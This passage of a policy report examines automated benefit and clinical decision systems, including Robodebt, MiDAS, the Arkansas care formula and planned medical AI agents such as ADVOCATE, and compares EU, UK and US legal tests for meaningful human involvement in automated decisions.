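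The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire with ten days to answer, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If no answer came, the software found the person guilty of fraud, with no official involved. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, whereas a discrepancy can have many innocent causes, including an employer's mistake. The process failed at the step where the software inferred that intention from missing information.

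This finding could add a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, so a claimant accused of receiving US$1,000 too much could owe US$5,000 before interest. The agency collected these sums from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when it took their money.

The agency later reviewed its fraud decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. Of the 40,195 decisions the system made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff. That makes about 44,000 false findings in total.

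The lower error rate in cases involving staff suggests that people helped, but the comparison is weak because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Even with officials taking part, a system that wrongly accuses 44 people in every 100 would still be unacceptable. The officials worked with the same flags and unanswered questionnaires as the software, so they often had little extra evidence.

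Claimants and legal clinics exposed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year and refunded about US$21 million after its review. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle with people who had sued over the seizures, some of whom had waited seven years or more.

### Arkansas: a formula staff could not explain

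The Arkansas programme, which pays for carers to help people with disabilities wash, dress and eat at home, most resembles Support at Home. Until 2016, nurses from the state's human services department visited each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of care. The department then kept the visits but used an algorithm to set the hours. The nurse entered answers to a long questionnaire, and the software used some of them to sort the person into one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

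Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help with most daily tasks, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When people asked why their hours had fallen, nurses could only reply that the computer had decided. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented recipients, nearly half of those on the programme, about 4,000 people, lost hours, and the average cut was more than 40%. Others received more hours.

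The failure was in the step that set the amount of care. It was partly a matter of policy, since the new groups gave many people less care even when the software worked as intended. The litigation also revealed errors. The vendor's version of the software mishandled diabetes, and cerebral palsy was not coded correctly, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Recipients kept losing care each week. They could appeal, but it is hard to dispute a number when neither the nurse nor the official at the hearing can explain where it came from.

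Legal Aid found the errors by obtaining the formula and working through clients' answers. In 2016, a federal court ruled that the department's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In 2018, a state judge blocked the algorithm because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The department replaced the system the following year. These rulings concerned notice and procedure, so they did not decide whether a state may use a formula to set someone's care hours.

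The coding errors could be found because the system was rule-based. A lawyer could change one answer and see whether the hours changed. This test would be less reliable with an agent because its results can vary between runs.

### Who could have stopped the chain

| Case | Who was in a position to notice | Why the chain continued |
|---|---|---|
| Support at Home | Assessment delegates | The law binds them to the algorithm's result |
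| Robodebt | Recipients, lawyers and tribunal members | The agency made recipients disprove the debt and kept using averages after losing individual cases |
| MiDAS | Claimants | Many never saw the questionnaire, and the system treated silence as guilt |
| Arkansas | Visiting nurses | They could neither change the hours nor explain them |

The people who knew a claimant's circumstances had no power over the result. Senior officials could have suspended each system, but they saw totals rather than individual cases, and they had reasons to continue that did not depend on the type of software. The Australian government had budgeted for savings from Robodebt, and Michigan's agency collected the penalties. Arkansas and the Support at Home programme had limited care to distribute.

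Another Australian case shows that a legal requirement for human judgement is not enough if nobody builds it into the system. After a change in the law, agencies could no longer cancel certain job seekers' payments unless a person had considered the case. The software kept cancelling them automatically between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes the likely effect as "profound, if not catastrophic".

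Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* identifies the provision as section 42AF(2) of the social security administration law. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) counts 964 cancellations, while Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, gives more than 1,000. The program ran as written, but the rules it applied were no longer in force. An AI agent working from outdated guidance could fail in the same way.

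Support at Home has the reverse mismatch. The software follows the current rules, but those rules prevent a trained person from acting on what they see. Staff training or a better display can help when reviewers miss errors, but would not help a delegate who has already noticed one.

How people discovered the failures depends more on the technology. A fixed rule makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, so legal clinics saw client after client with a similar letter. Once a court or an agency accepted that the rule was wrong, it could identify everyone affected. If an agent's errors varied from case to case, the pattern would be harder to notice, and a ruling about one claimant might be of little use in deciding the next case. Rule-based systems can cause very large failures, but investigators can later count and reverse them, whereas the harm from agents might be more scattered and harder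 to put right.

### Why inquiries overrepresent failure

Inquiries and lawsuits start when something has gone badly wrong and seldom examine systems that work, so these cases can't show what share of automated benefit systems fail. They are much better evidence of how failures happen. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* presents Robodebt, the aged care tool and planned changes to disability support as a series of Australian programmes, but programmes that ran without trouble would not appear on such a list.

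Automation may also have brought benefits that don't show up in complaints. Rae credits the uniform rules with shorter waits, and says the median wait for an aged care assessment is now consistently under a month, compared with up to ten months at its worst. The ANAO reports an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the new programme began. Comparing this average with Rae's current median doesn't show how much waits improved, because a few very long waits can raise an average well above the median. The government had also awarded A$1.5 billion in new contracts to assessment organisations, which could shorten waits without any algorithm.

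The cases also differ in how well anyone knows the error rate. Michigan's agency reviewed all its fraud decisions from the period, including those that nobody had challenged, so its 85% error rate avoids the bias of appeal statistics. Support at Home has no comparable figure. The independent review could produce one by drawing a random sample of completed assessments and asking experienced assessors who haven't seen the algorithm's result what level of support each person needs.

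If assessors judged the formula's result too low in 10% of 300 sampled cases, the true share would probably be between about 7% and 14%. At least two assessors would have to judge each case, since assessors may disagree with each other as often as with the formula. The review would also have to sample people with rare or fast-moving diseases more heavily.

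## How much independence hospitals and agencies actually give these systems

Michigan's rule-based software made tens of thousands of fraud findings with no official involved. The AI agents now in clinics seem to have much less freedom, although companies often advertise them as autonomous. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, surveys and programme documents, which record what organisations say they do or plan to do.

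### What builders and users reported

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, interviewed 20 people who develop AI systems, fit them into clinics, or use them as clinicians. The researchers approached some of them directly and found others through referrals. Each video interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what "agentic" means, how independently current systems work, and when people trust or overrule them. The team drew its themes from the transcripts rather than testing a hypothesis.

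One researcher called current systems "0% autonomous", and another interviewee knew of none that makes a clinical judgement by itself. A professor described software that helps program brain implants and cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they change. The founder of a health AI company wanted the same caution for paperwork. He said putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would eventually cause terrible mistakes.

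Interviewees thought agents worked best in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorization. One said start-ups choose these tasks because they generally don't involve patient safety. That claim is doubtful for prior authorization, because a refused or late approval can delay treatment, as has happened under Medicare's WISeR model.

The study is good evidence of what informed people saw, but it can't show what share of hospitals work this way. Most interviewees came from academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and the team didn't observe the systems in use. The phrase "a physician in the loop" also doesn't indicate how carefully the physician checks the system's work.

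The interviews ended in December 2025, and Utah's first prescribing pilot began the next month. One interviewee had doubted that anyone would ever want agents to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine. By October 2026, Utah allowed agents to do this for acne. Physicians still had to approve the early prescriptions, so close human oversight remained the norm, but a regulator had now agreed to a plan for moving away from it.

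### What researchers have built

Most agents in published research also act as advisers. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 papers from October 2023 to June 2025 and rated each system on 29 features as fully, partly or not implemented. About 59% of the systems had no treatment planning or prescribing function. About 92% had no event-triggered activation, which would let an agent start work when, for example, a new test result arrives.

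The rarest feature was drift detection, which means monitoring whether a system's inputs or behaviour have changed and correcting any loss of performance. A full rating required both an early warning, such as a statistical comparison of new and old data, and a remedy, such as retraining. Of the 49 systems, one, Polaris, had partial safeguards, and the other 48 had none.

This matters most for *staged autonomy*, in which an organisation reduces human review as a system meets set performance conditions, as Utah plans to do. With fewer people checking, a later drop in accuracy could go unnoticed. However, the ratings describe research papers, and a company may monitor its product without publishing how. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite an earlier review, by some of the same researchers, which found that only 5% of agent evaluations looked at behaviour over time.

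### ADVOCATE, an agent meant to treat heart patients

The most ambitious public plan for a medical agent comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds high-risk health research. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) invited teams to build an agent for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack.

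A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient. It would talk with the patient between appointments and read their health record and data from devices such as blood pressure monitors. It could answer questions, change appointments, suggest diagnoses and call in the clinical team. It would also manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions by itself for conditions including high blood pressure, heart failure and atrial fibrillation.

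In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents with a 3-year FDA*, the programme manager, cardiologist Haider Warraich, compares this to what a cardiologist could do over the phone. He says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cannot authorise an "AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes for people with heart failure.

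A second, supervisory agent would assess the risk, urgency, accuracy and uncertainty of each of the first agent's outputs, then let the output proceed or send it to a clinician. If the first agent's reasoning got worse, the supervisor could stop it and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H says it aims to move beyond having clinicians approve outputs before treatment. Health systems would still set limits and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

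Software would therefore decide which of the remaining cases a person sees. If the supervisor misses a dangerous dose change, no clinician is scheduled to look at it. Stanford University is building the supervisor, and ARPA-H lists its three planned stages as an outlier filter, a rule-based screen and an auditing agent. The rules could catch mistakes that two language models share. But if only flagged cases reach the later stages, a wrong dose that looks ordinary could get through the outlier filter and never reach the rules.

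The plan runs for 39 months:

- In the first 12 months, teams build prototypes and test them on synthetic patients.
- In the next 12, they prepare for FDA review and compare the agents with heart specialists on simulated cases.
- In the last 15, health systems randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care, and compare hospital stays, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events.

ARPA-H (2026) revised the sections on the patient-facing agent and the final trials in February, so some details may have changed.

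To finish the second stage, an agent must act appropriately more than 95% of the time and have a serious error rate below 3%. If the 3% applied to each medication change and errors were independent, a patient with one change a month would have a 31% chance of at least one serious error in a year. If the supervisor or a clinician caught 60% of the errors, the chance of at least one uncaught serious error would still be about 13%. Medication changes may be less frequent in practice, and the agent may do better than the minimum, but the threshold is much less strict for continuous care than it sounds for a single decision.

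ARPA-H has since chosen three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, to build competing patient-facing agents. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the trials, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. The budget is up to $33.7 million in the first year and $62.7 million in total. The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their awards. Atman announced its award in September 2026, which puts the deadline around September 2028.

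The companies are describing products they have not finished. Tempus advertises care "Without Direct Human Intervention". Atman Health (2026) says its language model will only interpret records and talk with patients, while a fixed engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria will make the treatment decisions. Updoc plans to check each proposed action against approved protocols. These two designs would make decisions easier to inspect and repeat, but the decisions would still depend on the facts given to the rules. If Atman's language model recorded the wrong kidney result, the engine could apply its criteria correctly and still raise a dose that it should have lowered.

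ARPA-H argues that the programme will improve access to care. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and Tempus cites research in which fewer than a quarter of patients with heart failure received all the recommended treatment. John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected to autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight, because mistakes can be life-threatening. The randomised trials could provide much better evidence on both points than Utah's agreement rates, but they won't begin for about two years. In November, Atman Health was still preparing its system for FDA review.

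### What American states are buying

Welfare agencies have a more immediate reason to automate. From January 2027, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law, requires many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to prove that they work, study, volunteer or are exempt. The rule covers the group that gained coverage under the Affordable Care Act, about 20 million people. States must also recheck this group's eligibility at least every six months. Previously they could do a full check at most once a year, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026).

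More frequent checks create more chances for error. If each check is right for 98% of people and errors are independent, about 6% of people would have at least one wrong result in three years of annual checks. With checks every six months, about 11% would.

States also face financial penalties for errors in SNAP food benefits. Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reports that Maryland's payment error rate of 13.64% could cost the state up to $240 million a year under the new law, which penalises rates above 6%. Maryland is helping to develop open-source AI to speed up verification.

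The announced uses differ greatly in how much they could affect a decision.

Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). These chatbots are advisory, but a wrong answer can still lead an eligible person not to apply, and that person would have no refusal to appeal.

**Document handling and data matching.** *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready to Implement* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey, conducted between January and March 2026, of the 43 states (including Washington, DC) that must introduce the work requirement. Six intended to use AI to process documents, improve data matching and support eligibility staff, and many others were still exploring it. According to The Beacon (2026), Missouri is one of the six and also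 mentions customer service. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims.

**Eligibility checks.** Florida lawmakers put money in the 2027 budget for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. The system is another advisory tool if applicants use it only to see whether they might qualify, but it performs the sixth step of the benefits chain if its result goes into the official decision.

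States already use rule-based automation to renew some people's Medicaid when existing data confirm that they qualify, which can protect people from losing coverage over paperwork. State officials told Tolbert and colleagues that data matching might confirm the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the work requirement. The rest would need to show it in another way.

Document software matters most for this second group, which would include 20,000 to 40,000 of every 100,000 enrollees at each check. If the software misread the evidence for 2% of them, 400 to 800 people would have a wrong entry in their files. Some errors would be harmless and staff would catch others, but the rest could cause people to lose their health insurance.

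People who are ill may be especially at risk. Most states plan to use medical claims to identify people who are too ill to work, but new applicants have no Medicaid claims yet. Thirty states plan to ask a treating doctor to confirm the illness when data are missing. This could catch many mistakes, as long as the agency doesn't treat a missing reply as proof that the person is well.

Someone would also have to choose how strict to make software that predicts who meets the Medicaid work requirement. A stricter setting removes more ineligible people but also more eligible ones. Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* points out that states would be weighing wrongful removals against federal enforcement for keeping ineligible people enrolled. An official may sign each case, but whoever chooses the setting will have decided much of the outcome.

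States have little time to test any of this. In the survey, 29 states said they had too little time to connect new data sources, and officials in focus groups worried that many vendors' products were untested and might not work as described. The federal government can let a state delay for up to two years but has said it will grant few exceptions, according to CBPP's *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*.

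### Australia's disability budgets

Australia plans to use software to calculate support budgets under its National Disability Insurance Scheme. According to press reports, staff will not be able to change the resulting plans, but the agency that runs the scheme says trained staff will approve them. Both can be true, since delegates in the aged care programme also sign results they cannot change.

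### When a person signs but the software decides

The examples below range from software that only gives information to software whose result the staff must accept. Several are plans, and their final rules may differ.

| Example | Steps covered | Power to act | Adverse decisions | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assistants in the interviews | Notes, summaries, suggested treatment | Prepares work for a clinician | None alone | Approves before action |
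| Utah's prescribing pilots | Questions, assessment, prescription | Can send prescriptions in later phases | Can block or delay a request | Approves at first, later reviews afterwards |
| ADVOCATE (planned) | Monitoring, assessment, prescription, follow-up | Changes medication | Could reduce a dose or delay a referral | Approves high-risk cases and those the supervisor sends |
| WISeR | Coverage approval | Can apparently approve requests | Refusals need a clinician | Reviews every refusal |
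| State chatbots | Information before applying | None | None formally | Applicant acts on the answer |
| State document and matching tools (planned) | Evidence, matching, extraction | Supplies facts for the decision | A wrong fact can lead to one | Staff work with the results |
| Australian aged care | Funding level and priority | Sets a binding result | Yes | Signs but cannot change it |
| Australian disability budgets (planned) | Amount of support | Calculates the budget | Yes, through a low budget | Approves but reportedly cannot change it |

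As the table shows, whether AI already decides with little human involvement depends on the type of system. The evidence mostly suggests that clinical agents don't. Benefit formulas can, even when a person signs off on every case, but they aren't agents.

A person's signature has little effect if they can't change the software's result, as in Australian aged care, or have no time to examine it, as in Cigna's reported 1.2-second reviews. The software may also have chosen the evidence they see. For example, if it files someone's proof of work under another name, a caseworker who sees "no proof of work received" can apply the rule correctly without learning that the proof arrived.

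The share of decisions that a person signs is a poor measure of a system's independence. Suppose one agency has staff sign all 10,000 awards but doesn't let them change any. Another has software issue 9,500 awards and sends the 500 most doubtful to staff, who change 100 of them. The first agency can truthfully say that a person approves every award, and its software has less formal independence than the second's, but its staff have no effect on what people receive. Finding out whether the second agency's staff changed the right 100 awards, and how many errors remain among the 9,500, would require a separate check of both groups.

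## What the law requires of human involvement

In the EU and the UK, the rules on automated decisions still apply when a person signs each decision, unless that person had a real influence on the result. American law mostly relies instead on giving people a hearing or reserving certain decisions for public employees or clinicians. Most of these rules cover both agents and fixed formulas, though few lawmakers had agents in mind when they wrote them.

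### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them about as seriously. Refusing someone a benefit clearly meets the third condition.

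The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was already an automated decision, because the score played a "determining role" in lending.

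The court worried that the woman might get an explanation of her score from neither company. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same could happen when a welfare agency buys an agent. The agency's staff sign the refusals, but only the vendor may be able to find out how the agent reached them.

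It is less clear how heavily people must rely on a system before its output counts as the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what the ruling's phrase "draws strongly" means in practice. Officials who accept 99% of an agent's findings of ineligibility would be acting much like the banks, but careful officials would do the same if the agent were right 99% of the time.

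Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, and it applies even if the person never objects. A benefits agency that wants to automate decisions completely would usually rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. That law must protect claimants, at least by letting them ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the agency also needs the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

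In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, whose software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. The authority found no meaningful human involvement, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the authority's view that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed.

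### The AI Act's oversight duties

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how a decision was made. The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, and for high-risk uses it requires human oversight even if an official makes the final decision. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

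Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors. For most uses, Article 14 doesn't require a person to review each decision, and it sets no minimum for review time or the share of errors caught.

The high-risk uses in health and welfare include:

- deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, including health care, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
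- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance;
- triaging emergency patients;
- AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment under EU device law.

An agent that runs a whole benefits chain would fall into the first group. But Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment, provided they don't profile people. An agency that split the chain among several tools could argue that the one reading payslips only prepares for the assessment, even though a misread payslip can determine the result. A formula made entirely of human-written rules may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

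These oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits eligibility, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, claimants in the EU depend mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way, but they must tell the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026), the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier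 decisions.

Stricter conditions remain for decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive information. Unless the person explicitly consents, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and must either be necessary for a contract or have a legal basis. An agency therefore has more freedom to automate a housing claim that depends on income than a disability claim that depends on a medical report.

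The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the ICO proposes criteria in draft guidance of March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

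The reviewer must do this for every decision, before it takes effect. If reviewers only make spot checks, the decisions they don't check are still solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement in the decision. By these criteria, a plan like Utah's, in which physicians review prescriptions after the system has sent them, would count as solely automated from its second phase onwards.

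The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A "reject" button on a screen would meet that test even if nobody ever pressed it. Parliament chose the word "meaningful" for everyone else, which suggests that the opportunity to reject a decision isn't enough for them.

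The draft is less clear about fixed formulas. It says a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, so software that only applies a rule that a person has set may not be making one. Its example is a shop's system that rejects types of payment card the owner has chosen not to accept. In another of its examples, software that assesses benefit entitlement through profiling does make an automated decision. A formula that calculates an award from income falls between these two examples, while an agent that weighs conflicting evidence is more plainly evaluating the claimant.

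The test could still change, because the government can make regulations that declare what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and the ICO has yet to finalise its guidance. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. In October the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents, due by 20 November. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says the responses will shape a statutory code of practice.

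### Notice and a hearing in the United States

American constitutional law concentrates on what the claimant can do about a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not stop someone's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. The recipient must receive timely notice with reasons, and can then present evidence in person and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official must decide, based only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

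The court limited this six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. The procedure a person is due now depends on how much they stand to lose, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. *Goldberg* concerned people already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, although the laws behind many programmes give them a hearing anyway.

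Neither case prevents an agent from making the first decision. But both make the notice important, as it was in Arkansas, where the state could not explain its cuts to people's care. An agent can write a fluent reason for any refusal, but that reason may not match what led it to refuse. A claimant who relies on it to prepare for a hearing could dispute the wrong point.

Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that *Mathews* should also require agencies to test their systems. A court must weigh the risk of error, which it can't do sensibly if nobody has measured the error rates of the software and the staff it would replace. This is their reading of the case rather than an established rule. The comparison with staff matters because human-run systems also fail. In 2023, nearly half of refused SNAP claims involved an improper decision or inadequate notice.

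### Decisions reserved for public employees

Some American programmes require "merit staff", civil servants whom the state hires for ability, to do certain work. Congress introduced the requirement in 1939, after political appointees had caused delays in paying benefits. The requirement now also limits automation, but federal guidance is contradictory about how much.

For unemployment insurance, Labor Department guidance from January 2021 allows only merit staff to advise claimants on eligibility, analyse the facts to decide it, and make the decision. It also bars automated findings of fraud or overpayment. An agent running the whole chain would seem to break these rules at several steps. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let software decide limited issues without staff, as long as the facts allow only one conclusion.

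SNAP's regulations allow only merit staff to interview applicants or certify them for food benefits. A study for the federal Food and Nutrition Service interpreted this to mean that software can't authorise, deny or change benefits, but can organise and edit information to "stage the case" for a worker. Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation never mentions a "final decision". The service's more recent guidance on advanced automation hardly discusses merit staff and relies mainly on a duty to report major changes.

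States must also meet deadlines. During the pandemic, unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims and could not hire and train enough people in time. Many experimented with automation despite the legal uncertainty. A strict staffing rule can therefore protect claimants from a bad system but leave them without money for weeks.

### Federal AI policy

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' own "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such systems, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who use them, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. "Principal basis" resembles the SCHUFA court's "determining role"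 and is similarly open to interpretation. The memorandum doesn't bind the state agencies that decide most SNAP and Medicaid claims.

In April 2024 the federal health department had given states more specific advice (HHS, 2024). The advice treats a tool that recommends eligibility decisions to a caseworker as affecting people's rights, just like one that decides alone. It also says organisations can encourage automation bias, for example by requiring a pace that leaves no time for meaningful review. The advice was never binding, and President Trump has since rescinded the executive order behind it.

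### Refusals that only a clinician can make

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software can still approve requests, so the law accepts the risk of some unnecessary treatment to protect patients from automated refusals.

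An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 is stricter about how the clinician reviews such denials. The insurer's medical director must review each one individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Reviews as short as those reported at Cigna would be very hard to defend under either law.

These laws may not apply when software rejects a request because a form is missing, since that may not involve a decision about medical necessity, although the patient still goes without treatment. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or to employers who pay for their workers' care themselves. Medicare separately requires a suitable health professional to review Medicare Advantage denials based on medical necessity.

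### Medical device or medical practice?

In the United States, an agent that prescribes could be subject to both the FDA's medical device rules and state medical licensing laws, or its developer could try to avoid each by arguing that the other applies instead.

Congress excluded some decision-support software from medical device regulation in 2016. To qualify, the software must support a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

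The exclusion fits the interaction checker in the warfarin example but not an agent that sends the prescription itself, because no professional reviews that agent's recommendation. Such an agent appears to be a device that needs FDA authorisation. Its developer could argue that renewing a prescription is medical practice, which states regulate. Utah used that authority when it waived its licensing rules. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* (2026) notes that President Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws leaves states' authority over medical practice in place. But a state can waive only its own rules, so Utah's agreements don't settle whether the software is a device.

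James Hennessy, a life sciences lawyer, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that an agent the FDA approves in January could work quite differently by July. He thinks none of the agency's adaptations are really designed for technology that evolves by itself. The FDA can already authorise planned changes in advance if the developer describes them and explains how it will test them. That works for scheduled updates, but much less well for an agent whose memory changes with every patient.

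The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA authorised it and the state agreed. The bill specifies who must approve the system, but not what a doctor would still have to check.

### An approval that takes 20 seconds

Suppose an agent gathers a claimant's payslips and medical report, finds the claimant ineligible and drafts the refusal. An official reads the agent's summary and approves the refusal after 20 seconds. Whether this counts as a decision made by a person depends on which law applies.

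| Law | Main question about the refusal | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Did the agent's finding play a determining role? | How much reliance is too much |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Could a competent official understand and override the agent? | Whether an official with that power must have time to use it |
| UK data protection law | Did the official consider the relevant data and have real influence? | Whether reading a summary is enough |
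| *Goldberg* and *Mathews* | Did the claimant get proper reasons and a fair chance to challenge them? | Whether the notice must explain the agent's part |
| SNAP staffing rules | Did a merit employee certify or refuse the claim? | Whether approving a "staged" case counts |
| M-25-21, if the agency is federal | Was the agent's output a principal basis, with suitable oversight and an appeal? | What oversight is suitable |

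If the refusal were a health insurer's denial on medical necessity, SB 1120 would also require a qualified clinician to have considered the patient's history. A twenty-second review of a summary would be poor evidence that this had happened.

Whether the official spent enough time depends on what there was to check. If the agent refused the claim because the applicant was 17 and the minimum age is 18, an official could check the date of birth in 20 seconds, but nobody could weigh a 30-page medical report that quickly. Under the GDPR, the agency must also be able to demonstrate that it complied, so it would need some record of what the official examined. In its draft, the ICO likewise tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

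In the disability case, a European regulator would have good grounds to call the refusal automated. The same refusal might satisfy SNAP's staffing rule, because a merit employee had the last word.

The European and UK rules also give agencies a reason to exaggerate the official's role. If a person was meaningfully involved, the claimant loses the rights attached to automated decisions, including the right to human intervention. They can still appeal in the ordinary way and ask to see their data, but a superficial review that passes as meaningful leaves them with less protection than no review.

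### The steps behind the decision

A longer review might not help if the error happened before the review began. Suppose the agent misread a monthly income of £1,140 as £1,410, which is over the limit. The official spends 20 minutes on the case, understands the system and has full authority to overrule it, but the file shows £1,410 throughout. This is a proper human decision on most of the tests above.

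SCHUFA applies to an earlier step than the other tests do, because the court treated the score behind the bank's refusal as a decision in itself. But that score evaluated a person's likely behaviour, and another company had produced it. The judgment doesn't settle whether a misread income, a failed identity check or an agent's choice not to request a document could also count as a decision. The UK draft emphasises evaluation, which makes it harder to argue that a simple reading error is a decision.

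Other rules treat the early steps as less important. The AI Act exempts preparatory tasks, and SNAP rules let software edit the information before a worker sees it. HHS listed transcribing uploaded documents and summarising case files among the uses unlikely to affect people's rights, but added that this depends on the circumstances. Even under SB 1120, the clinician might see only the parts of a patient's history that the software selected.

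A fair hearing or the power to override that the Australian Ombudsman recommended could correct the income figure, but only after someone had noticed the mistake. The GDPR's general duty to keep personal data accurate is broader because it applies to every entry in the chain, regardless of who made the final decision. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) reports the ICO's warning that, with AI agents, inaccurate information can spread through a chain and affect later decisions. But to enforce the duty, the claimant has to know that the agency recorded £1,410, and a notice containing only "your income is above the limit" wouldn't show that figure.

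## What working oversight would consist of

The official in the last example had the time, skill and authority to overrule the agent, but still refused the claim because every page of the file gave the same misread income. A check when the software read the payslip, or a letter showing the claimant the figure, could have caught the error. Each check has to be designed for a particular failure. Researchers have tested few of the mechanisms below in health or welfare, so the case for most of them rests on the failures they might have prevented.

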